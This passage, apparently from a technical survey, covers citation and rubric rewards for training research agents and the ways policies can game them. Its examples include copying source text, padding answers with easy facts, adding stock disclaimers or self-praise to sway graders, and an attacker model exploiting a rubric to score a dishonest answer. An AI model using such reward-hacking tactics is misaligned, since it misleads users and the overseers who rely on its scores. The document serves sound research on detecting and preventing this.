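In this example, neither reward penalises adding an irrelevant source to a claim that needs a good one. DR Tulu's formula leaves the score unchanged, and DeepRubric's raises it by about 0.03 because the answer now has four sources instead of two. Adding a source lowers the mark, from 1 to 0, only when the claim needed none.

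Grader errors could change which of the second and third rows earns more reward. The reward rises by 0.10 if the grader wrongly marks an irrelevant source as partial support, and by 0.15 if it wrongly marks an uncited claim as needing no source. Whether training favours irrelevant citations or uncited claims may therefore depend on which error the grader makes more often.

DR Tulu's formula gives 0.40 to an answer whose four claims all cite real but irrelevant sources, and 0 to the same answer without citations. One irrelevant source is enough for the full 0.40, because $V$ is a share rather than a count. DeepRubric's formula gives 0.33 for four irrelevant sources and up to 0.40 for six well-spaced ones.

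This is less damaging than it looks, because under GRPO the 0.40 has no effect when every answer in a group gets it. It matters when some answers cite sources and others don't, so it is a reasonable way to get a policy to start citing. Once the policy always uses valid identifiers, DR Tulu's formula distinguishes answers only by their average mark.

Multiplying $F$ by $V$ instead of adding them would give an answer with only irrelevant sources zero reward. Making such an answer score worse than one with no citations would require a negative mark for citing a source that gives no support. With a mark of −0.5, the average for the answer with irrelevant sources would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, while the average for the uncited answer would stay at 0.5. But grader errors would then do more harm, since a good citation that the grader misread would score worse than no citation. Neither team reports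 testing these changes.

As the last row of the table shows, deleting the two badly sourced claims earns as much from DR Tulu's formula as finding proper sources for them. A citation reward, like a reward for factual precision, therefore needs a separate reward for covering the question. Both agents get that reward from their rubrics.

### What happened in training

DR Tulu's citations improved greatly during reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues measured the improvement on a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature. Roughly, citation precision is how often citations support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall is how often claims have the support they need.

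| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |

The four commercial systems fell 23 to 53 points short of full marks on citation precision and 54 to 71 points short on citation recall. These shortfalls would be hard to guess from the content of the reports, since Perplexity's met 91.6 per cent of the benchmark's content requirements, nearly the same as DR Tulu's 92.4 per cent.

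The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the commercial systems. OpenAI's systems cited whole web pages, so the evaluators had to scrape the pages for evidence, and a page that didn't load properly could have counted against the systems. DR Tulu cites short snippets and was trained on a reward much like the test. The commercial models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

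It isn't clear how much of DR Tulu's improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps, because it had levelled off and its many calls to the grader made training much slower. They also trained from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward. The run with it averaged 60.6 across four benchmarks, and the run without it averaged 61.2. On the literature benchmark, where citation quality counts towards the score, the run with the reward scored 86.4 and the run without it scored 86.7.

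Citation quality did drop later in the main run, so the researchers turned the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. The comparison was probably too short to show a decline that emerged sometime during 2,700 steps. A model can apparently keep citing well for a while without the reward, but a developer who drops the reward to save money should keep measuring citation quality.

### Requiring a chain of evidence

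An agent can cite good sources for several facts without showing that those facts lead to its answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Chaining the Evidence*, using search agents that answer puzzles with several clues. Developers usually reward such agents only for the right answer, so an agent can earn the reward by following only the last clue or two, or by making up a link in the chain of evidence and getting lucky.

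Their remedy is Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, or CaRR. Suppose the puzzle is: "An army captain took power in a West African country in August 1983 and was killed in October 1987. Who ruled the country next?" The answer is Blaise Compaoré. The captain, Thomas Sankara, and the country, Burkina Faso, are *hidden entities*, which the agent has to identify along the way. Before training, a language model turns the puzzle into statements with blanks:

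- [Captain] took power in [country] in August 1983.
- [Captain] was killed in October 1987.
- [Answer] ruled [country] after [captain].

Each of the agent's responses then goes through three checks.

1. **Hidden entities.** A grader looks in the final response for a name to fill each blank. A statement with an unfilled blank fails.
2. **Cited support.** A program gathers everything the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, and the grader decides whether this text fully supports each completed statement. The program uses at most 20 cited pages, so that the agent can't gain by citing a huge number of them.
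3. **Connected evidence.** Starting from the final answer, a program moves between supported statements that share a name. Any statement it can't reach fails.

The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks. If the agent has support for the first and third statements, it gets 2/3. If it has support for the first and second but not the third, it gets zero, because no supported statement connects Compaoré to Sankara.

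This reward only adds a bonus to right answers. With $O = 1$ for a right answer and $O = 0$ for a wrong one, the total is

$$R = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,O\,\hat{R},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the response's rubric reward divided by the highest one in its group. A wrong answer earns nothing, a right answer without evidence earns 0.7, and a right answer with the best evidence in its group earns 1. Dividing by the group's best has a drawback. A response that supports one statement in ten gets the full bonus if no other response did better.

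Zhang and colleagues trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 puzzles and tested them on four search benchmarks. At the training context length, CaRR's average accuracy exceeded ordinary GRPO's by 5.1 points for the small model and 2.6 points for the large one. At twice that length, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. This table averages the small model's results on the four benchmarks at the longer length.

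| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples only | 30.3% |
| Then GRPO, rewarding right answers only | 28.7% |
| Then CaRR | 36.6% |
| CaRR without the hidden-entity check | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the connection check | 31.9% |
| CaRR with the evidence bonus for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the connection check, agents learned to find entities that matched individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. For example, an agent could name some other captain who was killed in October 1987 and cite a page about him.

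In the last row, wrong answers could also earn the evidence bonus, and the model did worse than with no bonus. Zhang's team explain that when a group contains few right answers, a well-evidenced wrong answer can score above the group's average, so training makes the model more likely to produce it. Rewarding support by itself carries the same risk in open-ended reports, which have no reference answer that could be used to deny wrong answers the bonus.

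Rewarding only right answers also made the evidence worse. The comparison used questions that every version of the 30-billion-parameter model could finish within the context limit, with about 10.1 statements per question. The number of statements that passed all three checks fell from 4.5 to 4.0 after ordinary GRPO and rose to 5.2 with CaRR. Some improvement was expected because CaRR trains on this measure, but the CaRR-trained agent still lacked connected evidence for about half of the statements.

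A manual review found that the grader was correct on 95.1 per cent of 164 support judgements. These judgements came from only ten responses, all written by the model before reinforcement learning, so the review can't show whether the policy later learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Unlike DR Tulu's reward, CaRR pools the text from all the cited pages, so it doesn't penalize a citation attached to the wrong sentence. It also depends on puzzles that have a known final answer and that a model can break into statements. Agents trained with CaRR scored 42.0 on a report-writing benchmark, compared with 39.3 after ordinary GRPO, but that score covers comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability, not whether the citations were accurate.

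### Finding the source an author cited

CaRR accepts any page that supports a statement, but scholars often need a particular source, such as the paper that introduced a method. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find such sources. The researchers took passages from published computer science papers and hid one citation in each. The model then searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and had to choose a paper within five actions. It earned a reward of 1 for choosing the paper originally cited and 0 for any other.

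This reward needs no grader, because a program can compare the papers' identifiers. The model can't invent a reference, since it can choose only from papers that its searches returned. After training on 350 passages, it found the author's source for 59.8 per cent of 299 new passages, up from 49.4 per cent. The best model tested, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, found 72.0 per cent without this training. A simple search for the passage's first eight significant words returned the right paper as its top result 35.5 per cent of the time.

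Real citation work would be harder, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose cited paper could be found by a search using the passage's own words. The reward also counts only the author's citation as correct, so a model would get no reward for citing a different paper, even if it supported the passage equally well, and full reward for reproducing a careless citation. Choi's team regard checking the evidence as a separate, later step.

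### Failures and checks

None of these rewards covers all five questions from the start of this section.

| Question | DR Tulu | DeepRubric | CaRR | AttriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Yes | Yes | Yes, using all cited pages together | No |
| Is it reliable? | No | No | No | Only through the author's choice |
| Did the answer depend on it? | No | No | No | No |
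| Did the claim need a citation? | Yes | Yes | Uses a fixed list of statements | Decided in advance |

**Invented references** are the easiest failure to catch when the policy has a search tool, because a program can compare every identifier with the list of retrieved sources. They remain a problem elsewhere, and Choi and colleagues point to large audits that found nonexistent citations in scientific papers. If the policy writes references from memory, a program has to look up the title, authors and year in a database and confirm that they belong together.

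A single invented reference should probably lower the reward more than it does in DR Tulu's formula. If an answer has nine valid identifiers and one invented one, $V$ falls from 1 to 0.9 and the reward falls by 0.04, plus whatever is lost on the claim itself. A developer could instead give a citation reward of zero to any answer that contains an invented reference.

**Citations added after the answer was formed** are much harder to detect, because a supporting passage looks the same whether the policy used it or found it later. CaRR's results suggest that unsupported reasoning is common, since the agents' correct answers came with connected evidence for only about half of the statements. But CaRR would give full marks to an agent that guessed the answer and then found a page for every clue. This isn't necessarily bad for readers, who can still check the pages, but it is a problem if the agent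 would have kept its answer whatever the pages contained.

DeepRubric's agent earns more for making up to six tool calls, which encourages it to search but not to use what it finds. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each search or page visit credit for the new evidence it adds towards the rubric, so an agent gets no credit for retrieving the same fact twice. Its average score on four research benchmarks was 61.7, compared with 58.2 for ordinary GRPO. However, the agent still gets credit for finding a page even if its final answer doesn't use it.

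A direct test of whether an answer depends on the cited passage is to change the passage and run the last step again. If the passage now dates the new name to 1985 and the policy still answers 1984, citing the passage as before, then the answer didn't depend on it. Mohsin and colleagues reward evidence responsiveness, which is the same idea. The policy shouldn't always follow an altered passage, though. If it has already learned the correct year, it should be allowed to point out that the passage gives a different one.

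**Over-citing easy claims** raises the reward in the same way as padding an answer with true statements. In the example with four claims, two of them badly sourced, the policy could add six obvious claims with perfect citations. The average mark would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and DR Tulu's reward from 0.70 to 0.88, though the bad citations would remain. The safest easy claim is one copied from the source. Shao and colleagues give the example of a policy copying text word for word to raise citation precision, a form of reward hacking that their changing rubrics can identify and penalise. DeepRubric's grader instructions increase the incentive to copy, because they describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to its snippet.

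The number of citations doesn't show how well a report's claims are supported. OpenAI Deep Research averaged about 80 citations per report and DR Tulu about 36, yet DR Tulu's citation recall was far higher. OpenAI's reports were also more than three times as long. A better check is to report citation support separately for the claims that matter most to the question. Measuring how much of the answer's wording also appears in its sources would catch copying.

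**Selective quotation** can pass a support check, even when quotes must be exact, because the grader sees only what the policy cites. Suppose a page says, "Upper Volta became Burkina Faso in 1983, according to some older books, but the change really took place in 1984." A snippet that stops after "1983" fully supports the wrong date. Menick and colleagues saw GopherCite choose misleading evidence in 2022, and Shao and colleagues still list selective citation among the possible harms of research agents.

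Showing the grader the surrounding paragraph would catch the problem in the Burkina Faso example. CaRR partly does this by giving the grader all the text the agent retrieved from each cited page. Neither method helps if the contrary evidence is on a different page. In that case, the grader needs to search for evidence against the claim without relying on the policy's choice of sources.

**Weak sources** pass every support check in the table. If B cited a forum post that gives the year as 1983, it would earn the same reward as A would for correctly citing an encyclopedia. Shao and colleagues included instructions to prefer authoritative sources in a prompt they used to create training examples, but the citation reward has no term for source reliability.

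One test of citations used 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. Each question came with a description of the evidence an expert would prefer, such as laboratory tests on patients' cells, and a grader checked whether the cited statements included any. Developers could write similar requirements into a reward for subjects where experts agree on what counts as good evidence. For general questions, they could rate sources before training or require independent sources for important claims.

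Even when sources are reliable, developers need to check whether the claim is true. Where the right answer is known, they can reward evidence only when the answer is right, as CaRR does. For long reports, they can combine the citation check with the claim-by-claim check. The citation check would catch a true claim with a useless source, and the grader's own search might catch a false claim that a cited page happens to support.

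**Graders can also reward the mere presence of references**, and some designs build this in. In DeepRubric, the citation reward makes up a fifth of the total, so irrelevant sources can earn up to 0.08. A separate format reward adds 0.04 for having any inline citations. Together, the two add 0.12, as much as raising the main rubric score by 24 percentage points. Under one set of grader instructions that Shao and colleagues print, a source for which only the title is available counts as supporting a claim if the title suggests that it is probably relevant.

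DR Tulu can still produce doubtful citations, as one of its own answers shows. The answer is about a variant of CACNA1A, a gene linked to an inherited form of migraine, and Shao and colleagues present it as an example of relating sources to one another. It commendably states that no direct laboratory measurements of the variant were found, but then recommends several experiments and attaches a citation to each. For the first, it cites a page as evidence that variant catalogues "emphasize the need for functional characterization". The page's title is about 90 variants reported for a type of ataxia, and elsewhere the answer cites the same page only for listing this variant. Judging by the title, the page is a list and probably doesn't recommend anything.

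A developer can test for this bias by having the grader score each answer three times: as written, with the references removed, and with the references shuffled among the claims. A grader that checks the sources should score the shuffled version much lower than the original. If the two scores are nearly the same, the grader is rewarding the look of the citations. The test also works on human labellers, as long as different people see each version. Nakano and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared WebGPT's answers with popular Reddit answers, which seldom cite anything. They removed WebGPT's references first, and people still preferred its answers 69 per cent of the time.

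## Writing a rubric for truth and restraint

Checks on correctness, abstention and citations each produce their own score. A rubric can combine them into one reward, with criteria for both wanted and unwanted features. For each criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, the grader records $g_k = 1$ if the answer has the feature and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. The standard reward, in the form that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses, is

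$$R = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{wanted}} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k\ \text{unwanted}} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

This is the weight of the wanted features that are present, plus the weight of the unwanted features that are absent, divided by the total weight. It ranges from 0 to 1.

### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubric rewards on questions that have no single checkable answer. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, most of them with a reference answer. For each question, a language model read the reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labelling each one essential (worth 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9).

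They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the grader marked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the resulting model scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings given without a rubric.

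A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rewards below were single ratings.

| What the grader was given | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

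Rubrics have to be written for each question. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse because it missed what each question required.

The pitfalls, which should matter most for truthfulness, had no measurable effect. Models trained with and without them both scored 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is difficult for a language model to predict which mistakes an answer will contain. They may also have contributed to the problem by instructing the model to begin every pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" pitfall penalises an omission, not a false statement, so it is in effect another requirement to include something.

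Rubric writers can also easily get the sign of a pitfall wrong. Gunjal and colleagues print two sample rubrics, each with a pitfall weighted −1. The medical pitfall describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, while the science pitfall describes something a good answer does, because it is worded as a requirement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. A program that applied the same sign to both would score one of them backwards. Writers can avoid this by describing every pitfall as a fault in the answer.

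### Rules for the criteria

Each criterion should contain one requirement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined 53,447 cases in which a training grader passed a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36 per cent of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. Separate criteria also show which requirement the policy is failing.

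The criterion should state the exact claim. In another 29 per cent of cases, the grader matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related idea or a mention of the right topic. An exact claim also helps a grader that couldn't answer the question itself, because the grader only has to find the claim in the text. Criteria also shouldn't overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that overlapping criteria can distort the total score. If a rubric contains both "denies that vitamin C cures colds" and "corrects the user's misconception", one sentence earns points under both.

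A rubric needs separate penalties for false and unsupported statements. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric only checked the capital, so the answer got full marks. This gap is common because rubric writers mostly list what an answer should include. In one medical dataset, criteria for what to include carried about nine-tenths of the weight.

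A rubric should give credit for expressing uncertainty where the evidence is uncertain, but only if the answer says what is uncertain. Otherwise a policy can earn the credit with a stock phrase like "everyone is different". The rubric should also penalise overclaiming in both directions. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote a standard for answers about whether vitamin D reduces mortality, where the supplied evidence couldn't settle the question. Their first version penalised only a confident yes, so a confident no passed as honest, and they revised it to penalise both.

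A rubric for truthfulness should never give credit for tone or for what an answer says about itself. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that learned to write lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the grader to judge the advice relevant. Standard disclaimers can earn credit in a similar way. Shan and Shao point out that a policy can satisfy a criterion about consulting a healthcare provider by adding the same sentence to every answer, without any reasoning about safety. If a product needs a warm tone, its developer can reward warmth separately, and only in answers that pass the checks on truth.

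Here are some loose criteria and tighter replacements.

| Loose criterion | What could pass | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the misconception and explains the evidence | A correction with no evidence | Two separate criteria |
| Discusses safe dosage | "Always stick to a safe dose" | Gives the adult upper limit as a stated number |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | "Historians may differ" | Says that the passage doesn't give the year of the name change |
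| Is accurate and well sourced | "Based on the latest research" | Unwanted: states a figure that the sources don't contain |

### A rubric for a question about vitamin C

Suppose a user writes, "I've got a cold, so I'm taking vitamin C to cure it. How much do I need?" The question assumes something false, and a policy that wants to please will just name a dose. A rubric might have these criteria:

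| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that vitamin C does not cure colds | Wanted | 3 |
| Says that it has only a modest effect on how long a cold lasts | Wanted | 2 |
| Gives the upper limit for adults | Wanted | 2 |
| Says or implies that vitamin C cures colds | Unwanted | To be chosen |
| States a figure that the reference material doesn't support | Unwanted | To be chosen |

In a real rubric, the second and third criteria would include the actual figures, copied from a source that the developer had checked.

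The next table scores five possible answers with light and heavy penalties. The heavy penalties are 6 for endorsing the cure and 4 for an unsupported figure.

| Answer | Penalties of 0.5 each | Penalties of 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: all three facts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short: denies the cure and gives the modest effect | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Padded: all three facts and an invented figure | 0.94 | 0.76 |
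| Agreeable: endorses the cure and gives the upper limit | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Blank | 0.13 | 0.59 |

With light penalties, the padded answer beats the short true one because it gains 2 points for the third fact and loses only 0.5 for the invented figure. The short answer wins only if the penalty for an unsupported figure is above 2, whatever the other penalty is.

The same weights determine how likely the upper limit must be to be correct before a policy should state it. A correct limit earns 2 points, and a wrong one is penalised as an unsupported figure. With the light penalty, guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 20 per cent. With the heavy penalty, the chance must be above 67 per cent. Both thresholds again follow the $L/(1+L)$ rule for abstention, where $L$ is the penalty divided by the reward for the fact.

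Because the penalties are heavy, even a blank answer earns 0.59 for avoiding both faults. Rezaei and colleagues instead subtract the penalties and divide by the positive weights only. Under their formula, a blank answer scores 0, the short answer 0.71 and the padded one 0.43. For any one prompt, however, this only shifts and stretches the scale, which GRPO's normalisation undoes, so both formulas give exactly the same advantages.

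The 0.59 therefore mainly misleads people reading the training curve, since a policy that says nothing would appear to be doing fairly well. The penalties themselves create the incentive to stay silent. Under either formula, a policy that only ever addresses whether vitamin C is a cure would score higher on average with a blank answer if it endorses the myth more than a third of the time. Rounding negative scores up to zero, as some versions do, is also a problem. The agreeable answer then ties with the blank one, so the policy gets no credit for replacing a false claim with silence.

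### Sums, gates and vetoes

When a rubric score is a weighted sum, enough minor facts can make up for a serious mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much harm this can do. It trained Qwen3-4B on generated medical rubrics and scored the model's answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. *Coverage* was the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* was the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

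| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

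The groups in the fourth and fifth rows are *gates*, meaning the policy gets no reward for a group unless the answer meets every criterion in it. A *failure clause* is a sentence that cancels a group's credit if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. Gates helped, but appropriateness stayed far below the untrained model's. The reward still adds the groups together, so extra material still raises the total. A single overall rating did about as well as the gates, so the improvement may come from no longer rewarding each item separately.

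Changing the weights didn't help in this experiment, although it reversed the ranking in the vitamin C example. The difference is probably that the vitamin C rubric lists the faults. The medical rubrics had no criterion against recommending a needless high-risk test, for example, and changing the weights can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't include.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes an easy way to find such gaps before training, which is to edit some answers and score them again. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by about one point, so deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording alone can.

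A *veto* is stricter than a gate because a single fault reduces the whole reward to zero. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, multiply the ordinary rubric score by the result of each veto check:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \times \prod_{j} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the answer passes check $j$ and 0 if it fails.

For the vitamin C rubric, one gated group could contain the statement that vitamin C is not a cure and the two faults to avoid, with a combined weight of 13. The other could contain the modest effect and the upper limit, with a combined weight of 4. A veto version could add up the points for the three wanted facts and give zero if the answer has either fault.

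| Answer | Gates | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Padded | 0.24 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 |

Both methods rank the short answer well above the padded one and give the blank one no credit. Under the gate, an answer gets credit for avoiding the faults only if it denies the cure, which the blank answer doesn't do.

However, grader errors lower the reward more under gates and vetoes. Suppose the grader wrongly reports an unsupported figure in 10 per cent of complete answers. The average reward for such answers falls by 0.02 under the weighted sum with heavy penalties, 0.08 under the gates and 0.10 under the veto. A policy could learn to leave out figures altogether. Gates and vetoes also produce more ties, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria in a single group, every answer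 received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers.

A veto therefore suits faults that are never acceptable and that a grader can identify reliably, such as a reference that doesn't exist. Endorsing the user's false belief is another good candidate, but a minor unsupported figure probably needs only a heavy penalty. It seems safer to have the grader mark each criterion separately and let a program apply the veto. In the experiments above, the grader read each group as one description and gave one verdict, which risks the same mistakes as a criterion with several parts.

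### Who writes the criteria

Experts know which mistakes are dangerous, but their time is expensive. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues report 48,000 criteria, almost ten per conversation. In their experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' own. A developer with a limited budget might therefore get more from experts by asking them for good answers and a list of likely mistakes, then having a model draft the rest of the rubric.

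Another approach is to derive rubrics from existing preference data. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed a language model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and asked it to write criteria that explained the choice. The model then used this rubric to judge the same pair, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the model picked the chosen answer. An 8-billion-parameter grader trained on this data averaged 70.1 per cent on a set of preference-prediction tests, compared with 61.7 per cent for the best competing grader of similar size.

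This filter is risky when the goal is truthfulness, because it treats the preference labels as correct. If labellers preferred an answer that endorsed the vitamin C cure, a rubric that rewards denying the cure would pick the answer they rejected and be thrown out, while one that rewards "supporting the user's approach" would survive. Liu and colleagues used two reward models, not people, to rank the answers in their medical data and some of their science data, so the rubrics could inherit any preference for agreement that those models had. A developer could reduce this risk by first checking the pairs for factual errors and dropping those where the chosen answer is false.

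Fixed rubrics also can't cover everything a policy will produce during training. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks. They prove that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric.

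Their remedy is to add criteria as training proceeds. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into new criteria. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight criteria. The method improved results by up to 8 per cent over fixed, human-written rubrics. The research agent DR Tulu also revises its rubrics during training, but according to Li and colleagues, it compares all the answers sampled for a prompt with one another.

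Comparing a policy's answers with one another misses errors that the answers share. Rezaei and colleagues instructed the model to base new criteria on the answers and not on its own knowledge. If both answers in a pair contain the false claim that vitamin C cures colds, no new criterion will address it.

Li and colleagues instead compare the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy seems to be exploiting a criterion, a language model rewrites that criterion or adds a veto. Otherwise, it turns the biggest difference in quality between the two answers into a new criterion. Theirs was the only method they tested whose win rate against the reference answers kept improving over 300 training steps. But the method depends on the reference answer being right, and GPT-4.1 was given the rubric when it wrote that answer, so a criterion that requires a false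 claim could make the reference false as well.

### Testing a rubric before training

A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter graders choose the better of two answers, where the worse one had the more attractive style. The graders sometimes had a rubric that the underlying model had written and GPT-5 had rated for quality.

| Rubric given to the grader | Tulu3 grader correct | Qwen3 grader correct |
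|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With low-quality rubrics, the graders did about 11 or 12 points worse than with no rubric. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because GPT-5 rated rubrics more highly when they favoured the answer known to be better. Still, the experiment shows that graders follow bad rubrics instead of ignoring them. Kawabata and Sugawara trained a grader to decide first whether a rubric was misleading and, if so, to judge without it. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 3 to 4 points higher than that of a grader trained without rubrics.

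Qin and colleagues looked specifically at rubrics that reward dishonesty. They wrote 169 tasks in which the question demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. The test has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and documents and writes a rubric.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, whether or not it is honest.
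3. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. A checker compares the attacker's answer with a list of what the documents allow it to claim.

The attack succeeds if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. One task required a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave 20 points for answering "0.0%" and 30 more for giving a number to one decimal place without hedging. The attacker's "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer, which explained that the documents gave no such probability, scored 36.

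On 150 of the tasks, the attack succeeded against 8 to 26 per cent of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates were 36 to 98 per cent. The attack never succeeded on these difficult tasks against rubrics based on the list of permitted claims. This is partly because the checker used the same list, but it shows that a rubric can reward an honest answer to these questions.

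Telling the rubric writer to reward faithfulness to the evidence helped somewhat, reducing the rate on the difficult tasks from 36 to 22 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Whether a rubric can be exploited also depends partly on luck. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each difficult task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that the attacker could exploit and some that it couldn't. It may therefore be worth generating several rubrics for a prompt and attacking each before choosing one.

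The exact rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the checker. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the success rate was 33, 67 or 76 per cent, depending on which of three checkers was used. A rubric that rewarded refusing every question would also do well on this test. Qin and colleagues therefore included 48 similar-looking questions that the documents do answer, and anyone repeating the test should do the same.

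Yang and colleagues use attacks to repair rubrics. An attacker writes an answer that gets full marks but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

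A grader using the repaired rubrics preferred the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out an actual bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

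Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by less than a point. These comparisons measured general helpfulness, so they don't show whether the repairs would prevent failures like the ivermectin one. The method also depends on the judge that confirms defects. If the judge wrongly treats the claim that vitamin C cures colds as true, it could count a correct denial as a defect, and the repair would make the rubric worse.

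An attacker would quickly find a flaw in the vitamin C rubric above. An answer could give all three facts and then add the false claim that antibiotics will clear up the cold faster. It would still score 1.00, because the claim contains no figure and doesn't endorse vitamin C as a cure. A criterion about antibiotics would fix only this one case, and "makes no false medical claims" is too vague for a grader to apply reliably. A better fix is to run the claim-by-claim check on the whole answer and use any confirmed falsehood as a gate.

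## Detecting when training exploits the rubric or its grader

Testing a rubric in advance won't catch every flaw, because the policy makes far more attempts during training than any attacker does. If the rubric score rises but the answers don't improve, either the grader or the rubric may be at fault. A *grader error* is credit that the rubric doesn't allow, as when a grader accepts "always stick to a safe dose" although the vitamin C rubric requires the adult upper limit. A *rubric gap* is something important that the rubric leaves out. Because of such a gap, even a perfect grader wouldn't penalize the false claim about antibiotics.

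Developers need to distinguish exploitation of the rubric from exploitation of its grader, because a better grader fixes only grader errors. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### When the grader gives too much credit

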